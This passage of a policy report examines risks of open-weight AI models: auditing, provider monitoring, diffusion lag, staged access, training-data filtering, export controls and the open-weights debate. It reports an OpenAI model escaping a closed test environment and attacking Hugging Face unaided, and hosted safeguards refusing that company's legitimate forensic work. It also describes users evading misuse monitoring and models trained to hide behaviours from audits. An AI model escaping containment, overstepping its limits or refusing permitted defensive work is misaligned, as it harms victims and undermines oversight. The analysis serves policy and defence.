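| An app store | The app and its answers during review | Changes to a model on his own server after approval |
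| A business customer | Whatever the contract allows | Products for customers who don't ask |
| A cloud provider | His identity, his spending and the chips he rents | The purpose of the work, unless it inspects private files |
| Colleagues in a laboratory | Data, code, weights and test results | Whatever they have no time or reason to check |

Sites, stores and customers can check a system only if its developer wants to distribute it. They could check a harmful chatbot or a medical app with hidden faults, but not the agents of most lone attackers in the recorded cases, who used the agents themselves and so had no product to submit. A cloud provider could check some of these agents, but a bill of about a thousand dollars for running one would hardly stand out among its other customers' bills.

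Auditors have the most access inside a laboratory, where the models are also the most capable. But an insider may know which audits his employer runs and can train a model to pass them. AuditBench's hardest models show how much such training can help. Outside auditors with tests he hasn't seen would make it harder to train a model to pass, provided the laboratory gave them the weights and the training data.

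### What open weights do for auditors

Auditors don't need the laboratory's permission to study an open-weight model. They can test the same version for as long as they like, train it, and publish what they find. An outside researcher studying a hosted model depends on its provider, which can replace the model partway through the research or close the researcher's account for asking dangerous questions.

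Looking at a model's internals has so far helped auditors less than better prompting. Shenoy and colleagues put the best internal tool at 44 percent on AuditBench. The three best tools in Sheshadri's own comparison all worked through text. One had the target model continue raw text, another had it write the user's messages, and the third put words at the start of its reply. Ordinary chat services don't offer most of these options, but anyone with the model's weights can use them all.

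Sharing weights also makes families of models easier to check. If a developer adapts a popular open model and uploads the result, an auditor can compare it with the original or attach an add-on like Shenoy's. The add-on works only on the model family it was trained for, but it can quickly check other models in that family. However, publishers of open weights usually keep the training data private, and in Egler's experiment training data was the most useful single resource.

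An outside audit, however thorough, comes after the developer has published the weights, when nobody can recall them. If the audit finds something dangerous, people can still warn users, and model-sharing sites can delete their copies.

### Watching the user

Providers of hosted models can also look for harmful use as it happens. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes a process that starts with a lead from an automated detector, a staff member, an outside partner or public information. Investigators read the activity to work out what the user was doing and, where they can, who the user is. The company then bans the accounts and uses what it learned to improve its detectors. Unlike a model audit, this can reveal what the user intends, because the user may have typed it in.

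*System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025. It received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans, about 3 percent of those appealed. The overall rate of wrongful bans could be higher or lower, because most banned users never appealed and Anthropic reviewed the appeals itself. The total also includes users banned for reasons other than dangerous use, such as living in a country Anthropic doesn't serve. For a study of cyberattacks, Anthropic drew on only 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse over a year. These figures don't show how many attackers Anthropic missed.

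The misuse cases Anthropic published in September 2026 show how people get past Anthropic's monitoring for a while. A group in Yemen developing guided weapons hid its purpose and spread the work over many sessions, so no single session revealed the whole program. The safeguards blocked many of its requests, but not all. A Russian team building attack drones had nine accounts and used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work. Attackers who steal a customer's access key work under that customer's name.

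A ban also leaves the user with everything the model has already given him. The group in Yemen had built simulation software that ran offline, so Anthropic's ban couldn't take it away. Most of these users worked in teams, but their methods didn't require it.

A user can also move to a model on his own machine, where no provider can monitor or ban him. One Chinese military researcher was already running a model on an internal network alongside Claude. Others can then notice such a user only when his work involves other people or their systems, such as when he orders DNA or breaks into a network.

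### How Hugging Face caught an intruder

Over a weekend in July 2026, an intruder broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts open-weight models and datasets. The intruder uploaded a malicious dataset that exploited two flaws in the software that processes uploads, then stole credentials and moved through several internal systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorized access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no sign of tampering with the public models.

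AI-assisted monitoring caught the break-in at Hugging Face. The company uses language models to separate real security alerts from the daily noise, and the connection between several signals revealed the attack. Hugging Face later changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that people may have been slower to react than the software on the weekend of the attack.

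Hugging Face then had to find out what the intruder had done, from a log of more than 17,000 events. It first sent the material to leading hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and the safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. So the company ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, on its own computers. AI agents using that model reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials the intruder had touched, and separated the real damage from decoys. Hugging Face estimates this took hours instead of days. It also meant the company could do the analysis without sending the stolen credentials to an outside provider.

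CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) slightly overstates GLM-5.2's role in its headline. According to Hugging Face, the model analyzed the intrusion, but the company stopped it by closing the flaws, replacing credentials and rebuilding machines.

Clement Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, concluded that all defenders need stronger models without restrictions, especially open ones. His company was more cautious in its disclosure, saying that the episode was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models and advising defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an attack. This is sensible advice for a company with its own computing equipment and security engineers. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a program that gives trusted defenders fewer restrictions, but by then Hugging Face had done the analysis with GLM-5.2.

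OpenAI had a particular reason to help, because one of its models was behind the attack. When Hugging Face published its disclosure on July 16, it knew that AI agents had carried out the attack, but not whose they were or which model they used. OpenAI identified the model as its own five days later, according to SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*. The model had escaped from a closed test environment during a cybersecurity test, and no human had directed the attack, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026).

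Much of the defense would work the same way against a human attacker. The monitoring responded to activity inside the network, regardless of who started it. A human attacker's commands would have triggered the same refusals from hosted models, because the safeguards reacted to the contents of the logs. GLM-5.2 could have analyzed those commands just as well.

A person might have been harder to notice, though. These agents took thousands of actions over a weekend, while someone patient could tell his agents to work slowly and leave fewer signals to connect. He would probably also want something from the break-in, such as a ransom or data to sell, so he might come back after the company had cleaned up. But few people working alone have a model as capable as the one OpenAI was testing, or as much computing power.

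The greatest difference is in finding out who did it. Hugging Face's logs showed what the intruder did, but OpenAI had the records of its own test. If a person had run an open-weight model at home, no AI company would have had records like these, and Hugging Face would have had to rely on its outside investigators and the police.

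## Can defenders get the tools first, and for how long?

Someone who runs an open-weight model at home leaves no records with an AI company, but the model is usually several months behind the best hosted ones. The *diffusion lag* is the time between when a capability first appears in a leading hosted model and when it appears in an open-weight one. If defenders get the hosted model first, they can use those months to fix the flaws they find with it.

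### How long is the lag?

A simple way to measure the lag is to take an open-weight model's test score and look up when a hosted model first reached it. The blogger yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, writes this as

Lag = *D* − *T*

where *D* is the open model's release date and *T* is the earliest date on which any hosted model scored at least as well. GLM-5.2, the Chinese model that Hugging Face used to analyze its break-in, scored 51 on an index of hard tests in June 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier.

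Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, used a different index that combines many tests into one scale. They put the average lag since January 2026 at four months, up from three in an analysis from October 2025. Comparisons between individual models are rough. In Epoch AI's table, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scores 151.6, a little below Gemini 3 Pro, a hosted Google model released five months earlier. But Kimi's uncertainty range, 148.4 to 159.3, includes the scores of both GPT-5, released eight months before Kimi, and GPT-5.5, released three days after it.

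The best figures for hacking come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, are 4 to 7 months behind the frontier. AISI's internal tests of models from early and mid-2025 had shown a lag of 6 to 10 months.

AISI tested models on 70 short tasks, such as taking a program apart or exploiting a website, with five attempts at each. It also used The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The table combines AISI's results with the four-month average and a figure from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* for a visual test.

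| Test | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General ability | The leading ones since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| Simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Simulated network attack | DeepSeek V4-Pro | More than 7 months |
| Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | The leading ones | About 7 months |

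AISI's estimated lag of 4 to 7 months is too short for DeepSeek on the simulated network, where V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been a leading model for hacking. But AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it may have slightly overestimated the lag.

Public tests may also make open models look closer to the leaders than they are. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers can't tune their models to. It finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If so, a lag of four months measured on public tests could be nearly eight. The post also mentions that private tests may overstate the gap, because some testers run open models through outside hosting companies that may degrade their performance.

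A later test shows that a single figure for the lag between open and hosted models can hide a large difference in reliability. On 23 July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart published an assessment of Kimi K3, a new open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) report in *Sovereign by necessity?* that it completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack, once in ten attempts, while the strongest hosted models succeeded six or seven times. In March, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had reported that no public model could complete a simulated attack of this kind. Judged by first success, the open model was only a few months behind, but it was far less reliable.

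Kimi K3 had not caught up on harder work. The institutes gave the models 41 real flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The most serious outcome was running code of the model's choosing, which the best hosted models did for 20 of the flaws on average and Kimi K3 never did. Overall, Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, against 76 percent for the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The institutes had switched off the hosted models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would get less help from them. Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from helping with attacks.

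Open models may be falling further behind in ability even though their lag in months has shortened, which gives defenders less time to prepare. In April 2026 Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, cited an AISI estimate that the capabilities of leading models were doubling every four months, down from every eight, according to Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government*. At the old pace, a lag of 6 to 10 months left open models behind by a factor of 1.7 to 2.4, while at the new pace a lag of 4 to 7 months leaves them behind by a factor of 2 to 3.4.

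The leading hosted models have kept improving. In December 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger protections and no deliberately planted way in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), they succeeded in every completed run, at a median cost of $168 with the newer model. The network had no human defenders, and a mistake in its router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

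OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If the lag of 4 to 7 months holds, an open-weight model with the same ability will appear between January and April 2027. This is a rough guess because AISI cautions that it can't predict from its results whether open models will match the unusually large jumps that hosted models have made since April 2026.

### What it takes to run the largest models

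An open-weight model can be too big for the person who downloads it. The main limit is memory, which has to hold the model's parameters, the numbers that make up its weights:

Memory in gigabytes = parameters in billions × bits per parameter / 8

Publishers and users often compress models to about 4 bits per parameter. The table uses that figure and leaves out the extra memory a model needs while running. A top gaming graphics card has 32 gigabytes of memory, and Nvidia's H200, a common data center chip, has 141.

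| Open-weight model | Parameters | Memory at 4 bits | H200 chips needed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 21 billion | 11 GB | 1 (a gaming card is enough) |
| Hy4 flash | 224 billion | 112 GB | 1 |
| Hy4 | 770 billion | 385 GB | 3 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 10 |

Hardly anyone can run Kimi K3 at home, but renting hardware is much cheaper than buying it. At an illustrative price of $3 per chip per hour, a server with eight H200s costs $24 an hour, or $576 a day. One such server is enough for Hy4, and two would hold Kimi K3. A user can also pay a hosting company for each request. AISI estimates that one long run against its simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for the hosted Claude models.

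If a developer rents hardware, the rental company has his payment details and can cut him off. But companies that rent out bare machines don't normally monitor what customers do on them, and he can move to a competitor. Hardware requirements mostly stop people who need complete privacy or have almost no money.

It also gets lower as developers fit more ability into smaller models. Tencent (2026), the Chinese company that developed both Hy4 models, reports that on its own test of office work, Hy4 flash slightly outperforms a preview version of Hy4 that has more than three times as many parameters. Because the test covered office work, it doesn't show that the smaller model is equally good at hacking.

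### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, named this interval the *adaptation buffer* in her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse*. It runs from a capability's first appearance in a leading model to the point at which almost anyone can get it. Toner argues that trying to stop the spread permanently will fail because a given capability gets cheaper every year. As the price falls, a government would have to watch more people, so permanent control would become increasingly intrusive. She argues that society should use the buffer to prepare instead.

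This is more practical than the worldwide surveillance Bostrom considered, but it assumes that the leading hosted model is hard to misuse in the meantime. Most lone attackers in the recorded cases used hosted models. The buffer ends on the day the provider releases the model if an attacker can get past the safeguards or steal an account.

Against everyone else, whether the lag is long enough depends on how quickly defenders work. Suppose defenders use a new model to find a flaw on the day they get access, and reviewers take 30 days to confirm it. If maintainers then take the two weeks that Anthropic reports for serious flaws, and an organization takes the 43 days that Verizon found typical to install the repair, the process takes 87 days. That leaves about a month to spare in a four-month lag. If the flaw instead waits 90 days for a reviewer, the process takes 147 days, which is nearly a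 month longer than a four-month lag but two months shorter than a seven-month one.

In practice, defenders have done worse. Anthropic gave its partners access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. By early November, almost seven months later, open-source projects had fixed only 12 percent of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them, though many of the reports were recent.

The buffer also helps only with flaws that nobody has repaired yet. A published repair helps attackers find the flaw, so an older model may be good enough, and they don't have to wait for open-weight models to catch up.

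Other defenses take much longer than installing a repair:

| Defense | How long it took or will take | Fits in 4 to 7 months? |
|---|---|---|
| Installing a repair in a typical organization | 43 days | Yes, if the repair exists early enough |
| Developing a COVID-19 vaccine and starting to give it to the public | About 11 months | No |
| Bringing the new US policy on DNA orders fully into effect | About 11 months | No |
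| Fixing DNA screening so that it catches AI-designed variants | Much of two years | No |
| Proving a small operating system core correct | Years | No |
| Replacing connected devices at the end of their working lives | Up to 20 years | No |

Defenders have to start work on the slower defenses before anyone knows exactly what the next model can do. AISI measured the lag only for hacking and says its results don't carry over to other fields, so the lag in biology could be longer or shorter. But unless it is several times longer, a defense against biological misuse will usually come too late if work on it starts only when a dangerous model appears.

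In computer security, the most useful preparations don't depend on knowing the flaw. After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC's Peter Haigh advised organizations to take services off the internet if they don't need to be there, disconnect old systems that nobody can fix, and practice recovering from an attack. He also told them to deal with vulnerabilities "within hours, not days", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Haigh acknowledged that none of this was new. An organization that takes 43 days to install a fix would have to change how it works to come close to his target.

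### Who gets in early

AI companies can lengthen the buffer through *staged access*, giving a capable tool to selected defenders before, or instead of, the public. If defenders get a model two months before its public release and an open-weight equivalent arrives four months after that release, they have a six-month buffer.

In Project Glasswing, the best-known example, Anthropic chose the members itself. The first partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic initially admitted about 40 technology firms and institutions but not most governments or central banks, according to Developments Today's *Defensive AI is advancing, but access is uneven*, a summary of Rest of World's reporting.

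OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber program lets individual defenders prove their identity to get fewer refusals on security work, and companies can request access for a whole team. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, the public version refused advanced hacking requests. The company planned to widen access and loosen these restrictions through its Daybreak program.

A bigger program helps more defenders but is harder to police. Suppose 10,000 people apply, ten of them are malicious, and the checks catch nine of the ten. The less restricted model then goes to 9,990 honest users and one attacker. A program limited to 50 large companies would probably keep that attacker out, but honest applicants outside those companies would get no access.

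Identity checks also do little against people using stolen accounts, as both the novice with 14 victims and the French-speaking activist did. They don't stop a reckless user either, because he will pass them under his own name.

People outside these programs still benefit if they use the same software as people inside. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows with the help of Mythos, a dental clinic in Peru can install the update without access to the model. But nobody in these programs is likely to examine software that a central bank wrote for its own use. Smaller countries are most exposed where they have built their own systems to avoid depending on American companies.

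Close ties to the American developers help Britain's defenders get the tools early. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that Britain's AISI can test major US models before release, and that two government pilot projects have used leading AI models to help find and fix more than 1,000 flaws in public systems.

Even a country or company that has access can lose it suddenly. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to provide two of its newest models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. American defenders lost access without warning, along with businesses and government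 users in allied countries.

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that smaller countries should negotiate guarantees of access, pool resources with their neighbors and keep open-weight models as a fallback. They doubt that more than a few countries could afford to train leading models themselves. They also acknowledge that depending on foreign models is mostly a future danger, because basic security failures still cause most break-ins.

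### Releasing a model without the dangerous part

Staged access doesn't help once a publisher has released the model's weights. A publisher can instead try to keep the model from learning the dangerous material.

Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tested this for biology in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text filtered in two stages. The first stage flagged documents containing suspicious terms, and a trained classifier then decided which of those to remove. The models trained on filtered text did about as well as the others on unrelated tests, but far worse on questions about topics that served as stand-ins for dangerous biology.

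The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on up to 300 million *tokens* (words or parts of words) of relevant text. The models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models that were given protections only after their initial training. This is a large improvement on refusals, which OpenAI almost completely removed from gpt-oss.

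The computing cost of such an attack is still small, however. Training takes roughly 6 calculations per parameter per token:

6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million ≈ 1.2 × 10<sup>19</sup>

A data center chip that does 400 trillion useful calculations a second would finish the training in about nine hours. Collecting the text is harder, since 300 million tokens is roughly 2,000 long books. Filtering therefore protects best against people who don't know which texts they need or can't get them, and much less against an expert with a good library.

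*Deep Ignorance* also found that a filtered model can use dangerous information if somebody puts it in the prompt or lets the model search for it. This is a serious limit because in OpenAI's experiment with gpt-oss, a web browser was one of the two things that helped most in biology. The tests used small models and written questions. Hy4 has more than 100 times as many parameters, and a model that large may be better at working out missing facts from related ones.

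### Can a model defend without knowing how to attack?

Tencent claims to have done something similar for hacking. When it launched Hy4 on 4 November 2026, it said it had restricted the model's security training to defensive work, such as finding flaws and helping to fix them. Sunil and Baptista report in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* that the company left out material on building hacking tools, breaking into systems and testing systems for weaknesses. Tencent's own security specialists tested the model and found no sign that it posed a higher risk of helping users break into software. Tencent also concluded that Hy4 couldn't make harmful biological experiments meaningfully easier.

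Tencent released Hy4's weights on 20 November under a license that allows anyone to modify them, with a safety evaluation card and resources for fine-tuning, according to TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026). Nobody outside Tencent seems to have published a test of its safety claim. In a convincing test, testers would follow OpenAI's approach to gpt-oss by fine-tuning Hy4 on the material Tencent filtered out, giving it a browser and a terminal, and seeing how far it got through a network like The Last Ones. If Hy4 failed without these additions but succeeded with them, the filtering would stop beginners but not a determined developer.

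Filtering will probably work less well for hacking than for biology. Most people never need a chatbot that can explain how to make a virus more dangerous, so a developer can remove that information with little effect on them, although some vaccine researchers would lose a useful tool. But repairing software takes much the same knowledge as attacking it. A programmer who fixes a flaw usually writes a small program that triggers it, to check that the repair works, and an attacker starts with the same kind of program.

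Some of the material that Tencent removed is also useful to defenders. According to Reuters, the removed material included reverse engineering, or working out how a program functions without its source code, and penetration testing, in which a company pays people to attack its systems and report what they find. Defenders use reverse engineering to analyze malware, and Elastic needed such skills to study VoidLink. A model that knows little about attacks might also have been less useful to Hugging Face, which had to make sense of thousands of actions by an intruder.

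A coding agent may also be able to rediscover by trial and error what its training left out, and trial and error is much faster in software than in a laboratory. In Zero Energy, OpenAI's models designed experiments and built their own tools when familiar methods failed. When OpenAI gave gpt-oss extra training on hacking puzzles, its scores barely changed, which suggests that general programming skill and persistence matter more than specialist texts. This is only indirect evidence, because gpt-oss's original training data probably already included a lot about hacking.

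Other Chinese companies have taken different approaches. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and that Alibaba unveiled its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. Z.AI, the company behind GLM-5.2, warned organizations about flaws in their systems before it published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August. Advance warning is arguably the most promising of the three approaches for software, because it gives defenders a head start without making the model worse at repairing code. But it works only for flaws that the publisher finds and the warned organizations fix in time.

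Xiaojian Li, who founded the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that leaving out offensive material balanced cost and effectiveness well but was "not perfect". Even if developers filtered every new model well, attackers could keep using the older ones. Researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organizations in 14 countries.

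### What export controls can still reach

The American order of June 2026 took effect immediately because Anthropic ran the models on computers it controlled. A similar order to Tencent about Hy4 would achieve very little now, because Tencent can't recall the weights. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models if governments apply them at the right points.

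One such point is the hardware. Restricting chip exports makes it harder for people in the targeted countries to run a model as large as Kimi K3, but it doesn't affect small models or a criminal who lives where chips are plentiful. Governments could also require companies that rent out chips to check who their customers are. This would reach more people, but honest customers would have to go through the checks too, and a determined user could look for a provider in a country without such a rule.

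Controls on AI tools work best before the tools are published. In October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce proposed banning the export of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks. The draft could also restrict the use abroad of models that officials consider "world-leading". Because Chinese companies publish most of the leading open-weight models, such a rule could delay the spread of these tools more than any American rule could.

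It could also leave many defenders without a fallback. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that open-weight models are more exposed to politics than people commonly assume. Hugging Face could keep its copy of GLM-5.2 whatever Beijing decided, but it might not get the next version.

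## Should capable tools be released to everyone?

In July 2026, reports suggested that some US officials wanted to stop American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Dozens of technology companies objected in an open letter, which has become the best-known argument for wide release.

### Who signed the letter

Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is the original version, dated July 24. Its 25 signatories include Microsoft, Meta, IBM, the French AI developer Mistral, Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, led the campaign. According to Ergocun (2026), he said the world needs both closed and open frontier models, and Elon Musk replied that Huang was right.

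OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not sign the open-weights letter at first. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, pointed out that these three sell closed models and would gain most from a crackdown on open ones. OpenAI soon signed, though accounts of the date differ slightly. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) lists OpenAI among 32 signatories on July 24, while Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google signed over the following weekend. Anthropic declined to sign. The later copy of the letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists more than 270 signatories by August 3, including Amazon and SpaceX.

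Signing the letter commits a company to opposing restrictions but doesn't require it to publish its own best model. Meta was among the first to sign, but it keeps its most advanced model, Muse Wonder, closed. Its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said the company generally does this for security and performance reasons, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. Two days before the letter appeared, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that OpenAI was warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models.

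Both sides also have money at stake. Shepard (2026) noted that open models could increase sales of Nvidia's chips by spreading the use of AI. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, warned of regulatory capture, in which safety rules end up protecting the largest companies from competitors. These motives are a reason to check the arguments carefully, but they don't make either side wrong.

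### Equal tools, many eyes and single points of failure

The signatories argue that defenders need models comparable to those of attackers to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. For example, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 after hosted models refused to help. The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models* reports that other security researchers have complained that the safeguards on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 block defensive work too.

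Opponents of general release can reply that staged access gives defenders these tools without giving them to everybody. That works for Apple or a large bank, but less well for defenders unknown to AI companies. The more serious problem is that attackers and defenders with the same tools don't get the same results, because defenders still have to get their fixes installed.

The "many eyes" argument comes from open-source software, where anyone can read a program, find its flaws and propose fixes. The signatories expect outside researchers to improve open-weight models in the same way. The comparison is sound for finding faults, because people with the weights can run tests that hosted services don't allow. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research".

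Open-source software and open-weight models differ in who has to install a fix. When curl's maintainers fix a security flaw, the people who install the new version are the ones the flaw endangered, so they have a reason to install it. If an open-weight model turns out to help with attacks, the publisher can release a safer version, but the attacker would have to switch to it, and he will keep the old one. A reckless developer might switch if the safer version is the default download, so public scrutiny probably protects better against reckless developers than malicious ones.

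People also can't read weights the way they read code, and even good auditing tools miss most of the behaviors that a skilled developer has trained a model to hide. In a draft on AI security policy, Eric Rescorla (writing as ekr, 2026) argues that running a model locally is somewhat safer than sending data to a provider, but that a local model may still behave maliciously if somebody untrustworthy trained it. He wants trusted developers to offer both hosted and open-weight models.

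The signatories' third argument is that a few closed models create single points of failure. The clearest case so far is the US export order of June 2026, which, according to Axios, took Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks. A company running an open-weight model on its own machines would have kept working.

However, the central switch that cut off Anthropic's customers also lets a provider cut off an attacker. Removing it protects users from the provider and from governments that can give the provider orders, but it also prevents the provider from cutting off malicious users. This drawback matters more when one user can do more damage with the model, so the balance can change as models improve.

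### Buterin's case for defensive technology

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, worried in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism* that trying to make AI safe by putting it under the control of one company, government or international body would give that body enormous power over everyone else. He also took the risk from AI itself seriously, so he didn't recommend building everything as fast as possible.

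He proposed *d/acc*, where the *d* can stand for defensive, decentralized or differential, and *acc* for acceleration. The idea is to speed up technologies that help people protect themselves, without anyone having to decide who the good people are. In computing, these include secure hardware and software whose properties users can verify. In biology, they include clean indoor air, early detection of outbreaks and faster vaccines.

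Clean air shows the appeal of this approach. Suppose each person infected with a new virus infects two others on average. If filters and ventilation prevent 60 percent of those infections, each person infects 0.8 others on average and the outbreak shrinks. The filters work whether the virus came from nature, a malicious developer or a laboratory accident, and regardless of which AI model anyone used. They also work before anyone has identified the virus, which avoids the delay that makes vaccines too slow.

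The weakness of d/acc is timing. Funding and installing filters in millions of buildings will take years, as will formally verifying existing software, whereas a publisher can release a model in an afternoon. Buterin's argument supports spending heavily on defenses now and publishing defensive tools, but it doesn't follow that every capable general model should be public before the defenses exist. In a January 2025 follow-up, he himself considered a temporary global cut in the computing power available for AI if the danger became urgent enough.

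### What nobody can take back

The main argument against wide release is that it can't be undone. Even the letter's signatories accept that developers can't control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. Irreversibility makes testing before release more valuable, as a calculation with invented numbers shows.

Suppose a month of testing before release costs users $10 million in lost benefits. Suppose also that the model has a 1 percent chance of having a dangerous ability that nobody has noticed, and that testing would catch it half the time. If the model's weights are public, the damage from a missed ability continues for years and reaches $5 billion. Testing then saves an average of 0.01 × 0.5 × $5 billion, or $25 million, which is well above the cost of the delay. If the model is hosted and its provider would shut it down after the first $100 million of damage,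 testing saves an average of only $500,000, so the provider would do better to launch and watch closely.

The natural argument against holding back a model is that somebody else will publish a similar one anyway. If a competitor would release an equally dangerous model three months later, holding back prevents only three months of damage, not several years' worth. The argument is weaker the further a model is ahead of existing ones.

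Elizabeth Seger and colleagues accepted in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) that open release had done a great deal of good, but argued that some highly capable models of the near future might pose risks extreme enough to outweigh the benefits. They said developers should not open-source those models, "at least not initially", and suggested getting some of the benefits of openness in other ways, such as giving outside researchers special access or releasing a model in stages.

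Those substitutes let the developer decide who counts as a researcher, and a company may not want to give its harshest critics access. They also don't help people who want to own a model rather than study one. Still, the proposal is more modest than its critics sometimes assume, because it includes the words "at least not initially". An ability that is dangerous today may be safe to release once defenders have fixed the weaknesses it can exploit.

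### A ban, or a test that some models would fail?

Anthropic's position is close to Seger's, though its critics often describe it as a call for a ban. On July 27, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered the letter in a post on the company's website. He wrote that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He also thought that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing to prevent misuse, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

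Amodei asked for three other measures. He wants governments to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, and to stop companies from distilling rivals' models on an industrial scale. He also wants every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to undergo mandatory testing for hacking, biological and alignment risks before release. He acknowledged that testing would work only if it were global and the Chinese government took part.

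Amodei agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access, increase competition and give customers more control. He disagreed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. For example, he worries that a capable model might let someone quickly weaponize a pandemic virus with widely available materials, while defense would take years. The laboratory trial with 153 beginners gives no sign that 2025 models could do this, but he was writing about future models.

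His post does not say what should happen to a model that fails. One possible rule might let a hosted model with dangerous hacking abilities launch if its provider monitors users, but block an open-weight model with the same abilities because nobody can monitor its users. Although this rule would not ban open weights as a category, it could end the release of leading open-weight models, which will probably all have such abilities before long.

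On the other hand, a publisher could respond to a test, but not to a ban, by making the model safer. Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on modular training as one promising method. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* reports that critics accuse Anthropic of talking down open models to protect its business. If that is Anthropic's aim, testing open and closed models alike for what they can do would be an odd way to pursue it, because Anthropic's own models would be tested too.

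### Bostrom on what to be open about

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Nick Bostrom treated openness about source code, scientific findings, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals as separate choices for a developer. He expected the short-term effects of more openness to be mostly good, since more people can use the technology and build on it.

Bostrom worried that, in the longer term, openness about code and science could tighten the race to build advanced AI and leave the leading laboratory less time for safety work. He thought openness about safety techniques and goals was good in both the shorter and longer term, because it helps all competitors avoid accidents and trust one another.

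A developer can partly satisfy both sides by publishing its tests, safety methods and incident reports but not its weights. But safety researchers often need weights to develop those methods, so the two kinds of openness are hard to separate completely. An older or smaller model may be enough for much of this research, and publishing its weights would hardly affect the race.

### The marginal-risk test, applied to Kimi K3

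Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues (2024) objected that many warnings about open models didn't account for what people could already do without them. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, they proposed a six-step test of marginal risk, the risk that open models add beyond existing technology. They applied it to two kinds of misuse and judged that open models at the time added little risk from automated searches for software flaws, but considerable risk from fake sexual images of real people.

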